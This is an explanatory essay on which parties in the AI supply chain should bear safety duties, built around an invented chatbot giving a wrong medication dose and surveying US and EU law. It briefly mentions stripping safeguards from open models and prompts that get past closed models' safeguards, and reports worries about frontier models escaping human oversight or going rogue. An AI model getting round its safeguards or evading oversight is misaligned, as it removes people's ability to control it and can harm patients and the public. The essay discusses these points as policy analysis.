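# Who should bear safety duties in the AI technology stack: component researchers, model developers or application deployers

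## The layers of an AI product and the people who work on them

An AI product such as a medical chatbot is the work of several organisations, many of which never deal with each other. Researchers devise general methods, programmers put those methods into shared software, a company trains a model with that software, another company builds an application on the model, and a clinic or a bank offers the application to its patients or customers. When the product injures someone, or when a legislature wants to prevent the injury, somebody has to decide which of these organisations should be responsible for preventing such harm. This is hardest to decide for the researchers who work on attention mechanisms, memory modules and optimizers, because these components can go into almost any model and their design does not show how they will eventually be used.

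Engineers call the stages layers, and all the layers together the stack. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. They prefer to describe the supply chain as a network, because one organisation can fill several roles (OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot operator) and user data flows back to the people who build models.

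### From component to clinic

Component research comes first. Its products are general components, of which three matter most here.

Attention is the step in which a model computes how relevant the other words are to a given word. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the token's query against the keys of the other tokens, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. The output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each query.

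Memory means two things. One is a cache inside the network that holds the keys and values of earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey, treats this cache as working memory, which becomes long-term only when software saves it and reuses it in later sessions. The other is a store of past conversations, which fits the definition in *AgentMemBench* (2026) of memory as the part of a system that stores and retrieves information over the system's lifetime. In a medication chatbot, the cache keeps information about a patient's kidney disease available until the conversation ends, and the store can retrieve it in another conversation a month later.

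An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's internal numbers, called weights, during training. After each batch of text, the training software computes which way each weight should move to reduce the error, and the optimizer sets the actual change. The optimizer is used only in training, so a finished chatbot does not run one.

None of the three is specific to any subject matter. The attention formula turns numbers into other numbers, whether they represent a prescription or a poem. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) describes the Transformer, the network design in which attention is a core layer, as the backbone of nearly all AI applications. Optimizers are also reused across models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a large Chinese model on 33 trillion tokens, using an optimizer named Muon for most of the weights and an older one, AdamW, for the rest.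 *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes models built for Portuguese, reports that the same pairing gave steadier training than AdamW alone in a test on about 25 billion tokens, and that the project adopted it.

The next layer consists of software libraries and computing power. Few companies need to write their own attention code, because libraries supply it. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, built one of its attention features on FlashAttention-4. According to the software company Modular, recent versions of PyTorch also switch to FlashAttention automatically where they can. A company may therefore use FlashAttention without anyone there having chosen it. Such dependence is common in software. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) cites an analysis of older AI frameworks, which found that one of them, Caffe, relied on more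 than 130 other libraries and that a flaw in a common numerical library could crash applications several steps away. The computing power comes from chip companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC and from cloud firms such as Amazon Web Services.

In the training layer, the model developer chooses the components, gathers the data and runs the computation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a current model that combines a new form of attention, a smaller cache, the optimizers Muon and AdamW, and a memory module named Engram, a large table inside the network where the model looks up short runs of tokens. The developers first trained the model on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. In a second stage, they trained it on example answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. They report that this second stage used no new method and that the substantive changes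 were all in the data. Two developers can therefore use much the same components and produce models that behave quite differently.

Fine-tuning is further training for a narrower purpose, using a smaller and more specific set of data. The original developer or another firm can do it. Brookings' *A typology of the machine learning value chain* distinguishes firms by their access to the model. A firm that holds the model can retrain and test it freely, but a firm that reaches it only through an API, a connection for sending inputs and receiving outputs, usually can't do either in any depth. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), an evaluation, reports that fine-tuning for medical use changes the risks of patient-facing AI without reducing them.

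Next, a firm called the integrator builds the application. It writes the model's standing instructions, connects the model to drug databases or patient records, decides what to keep from past conversations, and adds checks on the model's answers. It may combine several models from different suppliers. Brown gives the example of a tool that looks for cancer in lung X-rays and takes dictation from the doctor, using speech recognition bought from another company.

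Deployment, the last layer, is the decision to use the system on real people, for a given purpose and under given supervision. The supervision can change while the software stays the same. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes Doctronic, a chatbot that renews prescriptions in Utah. In the first phase, doctors review every refill order, and the company expects to move soon to refills with no doctor involved.

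### A wrong dose

Suppose a university group publishes a faster attention method and puts the code online for free. A company uses it to train a general model. A second company builds a medication chatbot on the model, and a clinic offers the chatbot to its patients. One patient asks how much of a medicine to take. The chatbot gives a dose that is too high, and the patient takes it.

Most of the invented case has a real counterpart. FlashAttention-4 computes attention on NVIDIA's newest data-centre chips up to 2.7 times as fast as a common alternative. Its code is free, though its authors come from Meta, NVIDIA and other companies as well as from Princeton and Georgia Tech. Patients and families have begun to sue over chatbots' medical advice. A Florida man has accused OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida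 man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. In another suit, parents allege that their daughter died after following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy drug, according to גואטה (2026), *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor"), on the Israeli site ynet. In both cases one company trained the model, built the chatbot and offered it to the public. The invented case splits those jobs among separate parties, and responsibility depends on what went wrong.

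A mistake in published attention code can shift the numbers slightly without causing a crash, so the chatbot gives a fluent answer with the wrong figure in it. Programmers call this a silent error. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, studied 70 resolved cases in two popular programs for running language models and traced 24.5% of the causes to kernels, the low-level chip code to which FlashAttention belongs. In one example, much like a dosing error, a model asked to total a sandwich order gave $29 under the reference software and $100 under the faulty software, with a plausible calculation each time. The developers spent months on wrong explanations. The serving program had misapplied the attention method, so even an "attention bug" may be the fault of someone other than the researchers who devised the method.

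*A weakness in the model.* Here the code is correct, but the model has learned dosing badly. It might mix up adult and child doses, or answer when it should ask for the patient's weight. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reports related research from Doximity, a clinical AI company. Doximity's own dose-checking tool outperformed the general models, a result that calls for some caution because the company was testing its competitors. This variant can also be hard to distinguish from a coding error. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) lists wrong gradients, the quantities that steer training, among the silent faults of AI libraries. Such a fault during training could weaken a model for reasons nobody can see in its data.

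In a careless deployment, the code and model both perform as their makers described, and the integrator has stated in writing that the chatbot is for adults and that a pharmacist must check each dose. But the clinic offers it to the parents of sick children and skips the pharmacist's check because it is short of staff.

### Duties, liability and blame

Being "responsible" for the wrong dose can mean several things. A preventive duty applies before anyone is hurt. The researchers might have a duty to compare their code with a slower, trusted version before release. The model developer might have to test its model on dosing questions. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) presents one such test for over-the-counter medicines. The clinic might have to keep its pharmacist. Liability is the obligation to pay compensation after someone is hurt.

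A preventive duty can exist without liability for harm, and vice versa. A regulator can fine a clinic for skipping a required check even if no patient was harmed, and under strict liability the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes, however careful the maker was. This difference is particularly important for component research. If researchers who work on attention mechanisms could never write a useful risk assessment for medication chatbots, that is a reason not to require one from them, but it doesn't settle whether they should be liable for harm caused by a plain coding error.

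Legal responsibility is what a court or regulator can enforce, whether before or after the harm. Professional responsibility comes from the standards of an occupation. A pharmacist answers to a licensing body and can lose the right to practise, whereas a researcher who writes attention code needs no licence and answers, more loosely, to reviewers, employers and colleagues. The two kinds of responsibility can differ. Utah waived the legal obstacles to Doctronic through a scheme for promising technology, but Perrone reports that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board then asked the state to halt the programme.

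People are morally responsible for what they can fairly be blamed for, whether or not anyone enforces it. Most accounts tie this responsibility to what a person knew and could control, and in a layered product knowledge and control are spread across several parties. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that no single party has a complete picture of the system, that moral responsibility is therefore distributed along the chain, and that putting every regulatory obligation on one party would make it answer for things outside its knowledge and control. (They use "deployer" for the firm that adapts the model, while the EU AI Act uses it for the organisation that uses the system, here the clinic.) This is a good argument about fairness, but the law has other aims too. An injured patient may be better off if one firm that is easy to find and able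 to pay is liable than if blame is divided fairly among five.

### Publishing, releasing and supplying

What the university group owes also depends on what it did with its method, and "component research" covers at least three quite different acts.

A research group may publish an idea without code. Its paper describes the algorithm and reports the measurements, and anyone who wants to use the algorithm has to write the code. The programmer is then responsible for mistakes in that code, unless they come from an error in the paper.

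The research group may release code. Dao-AILab's *Flash Attention CUTE (CUDA Template Engine) implementation*, the download page for FlashAttention-4, gives a single command that installs it. Any mistakes the researchers made in the code are then copied into other people's products, which makes the first variant of the wrong dose possible. The group can correct an error at the source by releasing a new version, but it has no list of users, takes no payment from them, and has made no agreement about use in hospitals. Permissive free licences also normally disclaim any warranty.

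The group may instead supply a part under contract. It then has a known customer, a price and a specification, and the contract can state who pays if the part fails. Brookings describes this arrangement for whole models, with the example of a contractor who builds a fraud detector for a bank and may also maintain it for a fee. A group could supply an attention kernel under a similar contract. If the chatbot company had told the group what the part was for, the group could hardly claim that it didn't know about the patients.

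The same person can research components, develop models and deploy applications in one year. Tri Dao, a co-author of FlashAttention-4, lists both Princeton and the company Together AI as affiliations. He would be harder to place under a rule that sorts people into "academics" and "suppliers" than under one that assigns duties based on what people do.

### Five positions

Proposals for dividing safety duties fall into five broad positions. The first places the duties on application firms, which are closest to the patient and may then pass some of the burden to their suppliers by contract. The second places the main duties on the model developer, whose mistakes can reappear in every product built on the model. The third divides the duties by role, according to what each party is able to do, as the EU AI Act partly does with its separate obligations for providers and deployers. The fourth applies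 once someone has been injured, and makes the producer of the defective part pay, whichever layer it came from. The fifth covers only researchers of general components and would exempt them from legal safety duties, though critics think they should at least try to foresee harm and warn of it.

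## The case for placing safety duties on applications

Supporters of placing safety duties on applications argue that danger comes mostly from how people use a technology. They think regulators should therefore write rules for medical chatbots, lending software and self-driving cars, and not for models or their components. In the wrong-dose case, the clinic and the company that built its chatbot would bear the safety duties, while the company that trained the model and the researchers who wrote its attention code would have few or none.

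### The California bill and the electric motor

The position became widely known in 2024 during the fight over SB 1047, a Californian bill meant to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties from a weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing over $500 million in damage. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the bill covered developers who spent more than $100 million on computing power to train a model, or more than $10 million to fine-tune one. They would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms, follow a written safety protocol, undergo a yearly outside audit and be able to shut down the copies of the model they controlled.

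Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, criticized an earlier version of the bill in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad* (2024). He distinguishes a technology, which people can apply in many ways, from an application, which someone designs to meet particular customers' needs. An electric motor is a technology, and blenders, dialysis machines and guided bombs are applications that use it. Ng argues that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful, and we would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs. A regulator can, however, examine a blender and work out what might go wrong with it and how to make it safe.

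Ng had already used the motor analogy in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum on AI, to argue against judging a model's risk by its size. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, he argues, but either can go into a dangerous medical device, and a small model can give bad medical advice just as a large one can. Supporters of compute thresholds disagree. Ng does want applications regulated, with stricter duties for riskier uses and for products that reach more people. For example, he thinks a company whose chatbot has 100 million users should face greater demands than a research project with 100.

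Gary Marcus, a critic of the large AI companies, replied in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047* that Ng was content to let society pay for half a billion dollars of damage. He compared AI with explosives, which also have good and bad uses, and whose makers must follow rules on manufacture, distribution, customers and reporting. Neither comparison settles much, because explosives, unlike most motors, are dangerous in anyone's hands, and which one seems apt depends on how dangerous one already believes large models are.

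Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he partly agreed with Ng, objecting that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

### The premises

The argument starts from the wide range of uses for AI models. Ng compares AI with electricity, which has so many uses that it is hard to say what it is good for, and he holds that the beneficial uses of models vastly outnumber the harmful ones. He is very likely right, but counting uses ignores how much harm each could do, and SB 1047 was about rare uses that could each do enormous damage. We therefore can't conclude from the generality of models alone that rules for model developers would do more harm than good.

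The case also depends on the claim that nobody can judge a technology's safety without knowing how it will be used. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) contains the fullest defence of this claim, with phishing as the main example. A phishing email may simply mention a deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, in places such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

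This is convincing for phishing, but it doesn't apply well to the wrong dose. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their essay mainly to misuse. They set aside people's overreliance on flawed models for medical advice, and say it makes sense to study models to understand such harms. A model that confuses adult and child doses is wrong whatever the patient intends to do with the answer. They also allow exceptions within misuse, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful regardless of what anyone does with them. Ng drops these limits when he cites them for the claim that safety is a property of applications and not of models. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to the essay, defends the more modest view that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting.

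Ng's next premise is that model makers couldn't prevent misuse even if they tried. Anyone can fine-tune a downloadable model to remove its safety training, and users keep finding prompts that get past the safeguards of closed models. Brookings reports that in 2024 a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Demanding a guarantee against misuse would therefore be unreasonable, but SB 1047 didn't demand one. The version its critics attacked required "reasonable assurance", explicitly short of full certainty, and the final version required reasonable care. A developer who can't rule out misuse can still test for it and protect the model's weights from theft.

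The strongest premise is that applications are specific enough to regulate well. A regulator of medication chatbots can specify which drugs and patients a chatbot is for, how often it is allowed to be wrong and when a pharmacist must step in. Nobody could write such rules for a general model, let alone for an attention method.

### Who gains from a general technology

Ng's last premise is that rules for a technology burden all its uses, good and bad. Two results in economics help show how serious this burden could be, although neither is about safety.

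In *General purpose technologies: 'Engines of growth'?* (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg studied technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors, that spread through the economy, keep improving, and make further inventions possible in the industries that use them. The inventor pays for an improvement, but those industries get much of the gain. In a simplified version of their model, an improvement is worth making if v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ > c, where each v is the gain to one application and c is the cost. An inventor who receives a fraction s of the gains will make it only if s(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) > c.

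Suppose a faster attention method costs 10 to develop and is worth 5 to each of ten applications, or 50 in all. An inventor who receives 30% of the gains gets 15, so he or she develops it. If a safety duty adds 8 to the cost, the total is 18 and the inventor drops the project, even though society would still have gained 32, not counting any harm the duty prevents. The same duty would be less likely to stop worthwhile work if it fell on someone who kept more of the gains.

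The result assumes that the inventor and the users deal at arm's length, that the inventor cannot charge each user the full value, and that improvements at one layer make improvements at the other more valuable. These assumptions fit AI fairly well, and free research code best. But an inventor who receives little of the benefit usually bears little of any harm too, which is Marcus's complaint. Safety testing of a shared component is itself an improvement that benefits many applications, so the theory predicts too little of it. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, application firms also create value that others receive, so duties on them can discourage useful work as well. The theory supports public funding for upstream testing at least as well as it supports an exemption.

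The other result, from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's *Optimal Taxation and Public Production* (1971), is that under certain conditions a government should raise revenue by taxing final goods and not the intermediate goods that firms buy to make other things. A tax on motors leads manufacturers to use fewer of them even where a motor is the cheapest way to do the job, so the economy produces less from the same resources. The government could raise the same money by taxing blenders and other finished products, without distorting how firms make them.

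A costly rule for attention code could push developers towards worse methods in every product, including harmless ones such as poetry apps, whereas a rule for medication chatbots affects only those products. This is a good reason to prefer application rules where the danger varies with the use.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. A dollar of tax is worth the same wherever the government collects it, but an hour of safety testing can prevent much more harm at one layer than at another. Diamond and Mirrlees also assume competitive markets, no untaxed pure profits and no harmful side effects. When an intermediate good does cause harm, economists commonly recommend taxing it at the source, as with coal burned in power stations. Diamond and Mirrlees further assume that the government can tax each final good at its own rate. Regulators can't do the equivalent for AI if people build applications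 on downloaded models without their knowledge.

### Why the argument favours component researchers

If these premises justify sparing model developers from safety duties, they justify sparing component researchers even more. A language model works with language, and its developer chose the training data and trained it to refuse some requests, whereas an attention method has no subject matter and can't refuse anything. Ng describes a trained model that no end user can reach yet as essentially a piece of math, a description that fits the attention formula much better.

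Component researchers also have less control after release. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, because a host can review many past queries from the same account. They add that developers, who profit from beneficial uses, should morally bear some of the social costs of harmful ones. A university group that gives its code away doesn't host the model or earn such profits. Even Marcus's case for SB 1047 relies on the covered companies being worth billions and able to afford a few tests. He points out that the bill's strictest rules would have exempted nearly all academic research.

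One can therefore reject Ng's argument when it is applied to large models and accept it for attention methods. The argument doesn't excuse coding errors, however, since finding them doesn't require knowing the application.

### Agents, shared faults and repairs

Unlike a motor, a model acting as an agent picks its own steps toward the goal it is given, and it may pick steps that neither its developer nor its user wanted. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports growing worry among US lawmakers about developers losing control of frontier models. A letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups refers to models escaping human oversight and to loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. A law that covered only applications sold to the public would miss unreleased models,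 because they have no customers or outside deployers.

Defenders of application rules can reply that a company which gives its own model tools and internet access is using it, and should have a deployer's duties for that use. This is reasonable, but it gives up much of what Ng wanted, because the duties would then reach the model developer before any product exists. Ng himself replied that the danger is tiny. In his Senate statement he put the chance of a leading system going rogue in a way that threatens humanity at under 1 in 1,000, the chance that other systems fail to stop it at under 1 in 100, and the chance that it gains the means to cause extinction at under 1 in 100. He multiplied these to get 1 in 10 million over a century. He offered the calculation as an illustration, but the true risk could be much higher if leading systems share training methods, because whatever makes one go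 wrong may also make the others fail to stop it. The calculation also leaves out the considerable damage that agents can do short of extinction.

Some hazards also carry over from a model to every application built on it. If a model has learned the wrong dose of a medicine for children, every chatbot that uses the model may repeat the mistake. Ng's rule that duties should grow with an application's reach would place heavy duties on a large developer that runs its own popular chatbot. It would place much lighter duties on 10,000 small firms that each built a chatbot with 1,000 users on the same model, even though the fault would reach 10 million people in total.

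The analogy is imperfect even for actual motors. A motor with bad insulation can shock someone whether it is in a blender or a dialysis machine, and the manufacturer can test the insulation without knowing which product the motor will go into. People who hold this position could accept a duty to test for such faults and still oppose liability for what customers do with a sound motor. That seems the most defensible version of their view, but it means some duties belong upstream.

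The remaining difficulty is that a clinic that discovers a dosing error inside a model can't retrain the model, and often the integrator can't either. They can add a dose checker, restore the pharmacist's review, switch models or withdraw the chatbot. Supporters of placing duties on applications consider this enough because a clinic should not offer a product it can't make safe, and because firms with safety duties will demand test results and warranties from their suppliers. Those demands work when the buyer can bargain, but a small clinic facing a large developer's standard terms often can't, and free research code has no seller to bargain with. Separately, whether prevention would be cheaper upstream depends on the fault.

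### Shields for developers in Congress

Parts of the application view appear in federal proposals. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in June of that year. The bill covers errors by AI products, not deliberate misuse. It would give developers immunity from civil suits when a licensed professional uses the product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish a description of the model's training data, testing and limits, and the instructions that shape its behaviour. They would have to update these documents within 30 days of finding a serious new fault. Developers would lose the protection for reckless or wilful misconduct.

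If a pharmacist consulted the chatbot and passed on its wrong dose, the model developer could be immune, and the patient would have to seek compensation from the pharmacist. In the invented case the patient asked the chatbot directly, so the immunity probably wouldn't apply. A developer's protection could therefore depend on whether a clinic still employed a pharmacist. The bill also defines "developer" to include anyone who substantially contributes to creating an AI product, which might cover people who write attention code. They have no model to describe, so they could hardly meet the conditions for immunity, but the bill would not create any new liability for them.

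The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, is closer to Ng's position. It would stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. It recommends relying on existing sector regulators rather than creating a new one for AI, and would let states keep enforcing general laws on fraud and consumer protection. If the clinic broke the law by skipping the pharmacist's check, a state couldn't penalise the model developer for the clinic's conduct. The limit on developer penalties might not protect a developer whose model had learned dosing badly.

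The law firm Proskauer, in *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, compares this shield with Section 230, the federal law that prevents courts from treating online platforms as the publishers of their users' posts. The White House version, however, is framed as a limit on state penalties. Another firm, Alston & Bird, finds it unclear how far the clause is meant to displace state law.

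Later proposals put more weight on developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties (LegiScan, *US HB9925*), would require transparency and independent assessments from developers with large research budgets. Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill would bar states from adding obligations for developers on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. States could still make rules for deployers and users, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since called for letting states keep stronger protections.

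In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe releases. The commerce secretary might also be able to ask developers for proof that they had taken reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The senators had published no text when Stan wrote in September.

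None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists that bill as still in committee, and it and the FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless they pass first. Democrats will then control both houses, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts closer scrutiny of how companies test their models before release. That makes a broad shield for developers less likely. But Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026) points out that new legislation would still have to survive a veto by a president whose administration favours light regulation.

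## The case for placing the main duties on model developers

A model's faults carry over to the products built on it. Supporters of placing the main safety duties on model developers therefore want the company that trained the model to look for dangerous abilities and faults before anyone else uses it. In the wrong-dose case, that company would bear most of the burden, while the chatbot firm and the clinic would have narrower duties.

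### Testing, numbers and money

Testers can't check for a dangerous ability until a model has been trained. Nobody can tell from attention code or an optimizer's formula whether a future model will write malicious software or confuse adult and child doses. Before training, the model's weights are random and it can't do anything useful. After training, a tester can ask it ten thousand dosing questions and count the errors. The developer can run such tests before release, when it can still retrain the model or hold it back. An integrator usually gets access only once the model is on sale.

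Few developers train the largest models, so regulators would also have few companies to supervise. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for advanced models. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the code, and recommended a unit of 100 staff to supervise them. A unit of that size could get to know 15 developers well, but not the thousands of firms that build on their models.

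One test of a model can serve all of those firms. Suppose a thorough dosing test costs $200,000, 1,000 chatbots use the same model, and the test would prevent an average of $2,000 of harm per chatbot. No chatbot firm would spend $200,000 to prevent $2,000 of harm, even if it had to compensate every patient in full. But across all the chatbots, the test would prevent $2 million of harm, ten times its cost, so somebody should run it once. The chatbot firms could share the cost, but they would have to find each other first, and each would gain by leaving the others to pay. This argument works only for faults that are the same in every application. An integrator whose fine-tuning changes the doses has to test again.

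Small deployers also couldn't pay for a catastrophe. Imagine a firm with $2 million in assets that runs an AI agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But the firm can't lose more than its $2 million, so its expected loss is only $200, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to spend more than that. Economists call such firms judgment-proof. A large developer has much more to lose. Compulsory insurance for small firms would be another solution, if insurers were willing to sell it. Even a large developer couldn't pay for the worst disasters that legislators have in mind, so the argument supports duties that apply before harm occurs more strongly than it supports relying on developers for compensation.

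These arguments are strongest for abilities that a model has in any setting, such as finding flaws in software, and much weaker for dangers that depend on where the model is used. A developer cannot test, for example, whether a clinic using the model will keep its pharmacist.

### What the EU requires of model providers

The EU AI Act comes closest to putting this position into law, although it also has separate rules for applications. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The duties for models fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A free model counts as placed on the market if the provider supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

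The Act sets no numerical threshold for when a model is general-purpose, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) do. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is the usual measure of a model's scale. The threshold is only an indication, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

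For many language models, developers can estimate the total with a simple formula from the guidelines:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (essentially the model's weights), and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, just under the threshold.

Providers of general-purpose models have four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give integrators the information they need to use the model properly, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence, publish its weights and don't charge for it are exempt from the first two. Providers must document the tests they ran, but none of the four duties requires them to make the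 model safe or to test its answers to dosing questions.

The Act's safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

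A provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing power in advance, this can mean notifying before training starts. *Article 52* lets a provider argue that its model is an exception. According to the guidelines, the provider can't base this argument on its safety measures, because a model with good safeguards still poses a risk that somebody has to manage.

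Most wrong doses would not be systemic risks, since a small and fairly weak model can give them too, but they could still trigger a report. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, a company whose systemic-risk model was involved in a death must report it within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement, or within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The company must eventually provide a root cause analysis, which is one of the few points in the Act's system where a coding error in a component might come to light.

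These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a model off the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

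The duties for high-risk applications will start much later, in December 2027 for some applications and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A chatbot must already disclose that it is an AI, and other laws, such as those on medical devices, may apply to it. But for now the Act's enforceable safety duties fall much more heavily on the largest model developers than on firms that build medical applications.

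### The one-third rule

Many firms don't train a model from nothing but modify someone else's. The Act doesn't specify when such a firm becomes a provider in its own right. In the guidelines, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission takes as a sign of this that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. (Article 25 contains a different rule, for firms that change or rebrand high-risk AI systems.)

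If the model in the medication chatbot took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a firm that used more than a third of that (10²⁴ FLOP) to modify it would normally become the provider of the modified version. Its duties would cover only the modification. For example, it would have to document the new training data but not the original developer's.

The chatbot company is unlikely to come close to this figure. If the model has 70 billion parameters, the formula implies that it was originally trained on about 7 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of medical text would take 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/2,400 of the threshold. The company would need about 2.4 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. The Commission expects that few modifications currently qualify.

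If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of 10²³ FLOP instead, or about 3.3 × 10²², because the original model is below the systemic-risk threshold. This is about a thirtieth of the limit for a company that does know the figure, but still about 80 times the compute used for the fine-tuning. Original developers can therefore help their customers avoid the lower limit by disclosing their training compute.

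The modified model would not normally become a systemic-risk model at the one-third threshold. Compute already spent on reused weights counts towards the total, which would be 3 × 10²⁴ + 10²⁴ = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To pass the 10²⁵ threshold, the company would have to add more than 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the original model's 3 × 10²⁴. But if the original were already a systemic-risk model, a company that crossed the one-third threshold would take on the full set of safety duties for the new version.

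The amount of compute used to fine-tune a model is a reasonable measure of how much the model has changed overall, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model has become more dangerous to patients, because a small amount of fine-tuning can change the doses that a chatbot recommends. The law firm CMS concludes in *General-purpose AI models* that a company doing only modest fine-tuning remains the provider of an AI system and takes on no duties for the model.

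Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by another law firm, suggests that responsibility for documenting the change implicitly stays with the original provider, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the original provider what it changed. Orrick advises providers to require such reports by contract, which they can't easily do with freely downloadable models. It is also unclear whether several small modifications count together, so Orrick recommends that firms keep a running total.

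### California, New York and the US Senate

California and New York have passed narrower laws. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Its most demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

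These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. It relies mainly on disclosure. Developers must describe their safety practices and follow them, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state doesn't approve models or require the outside audits that SB 1047 would have imposed.

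New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and the amended act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. It is stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, penalties for repeat violations reach $3 million, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

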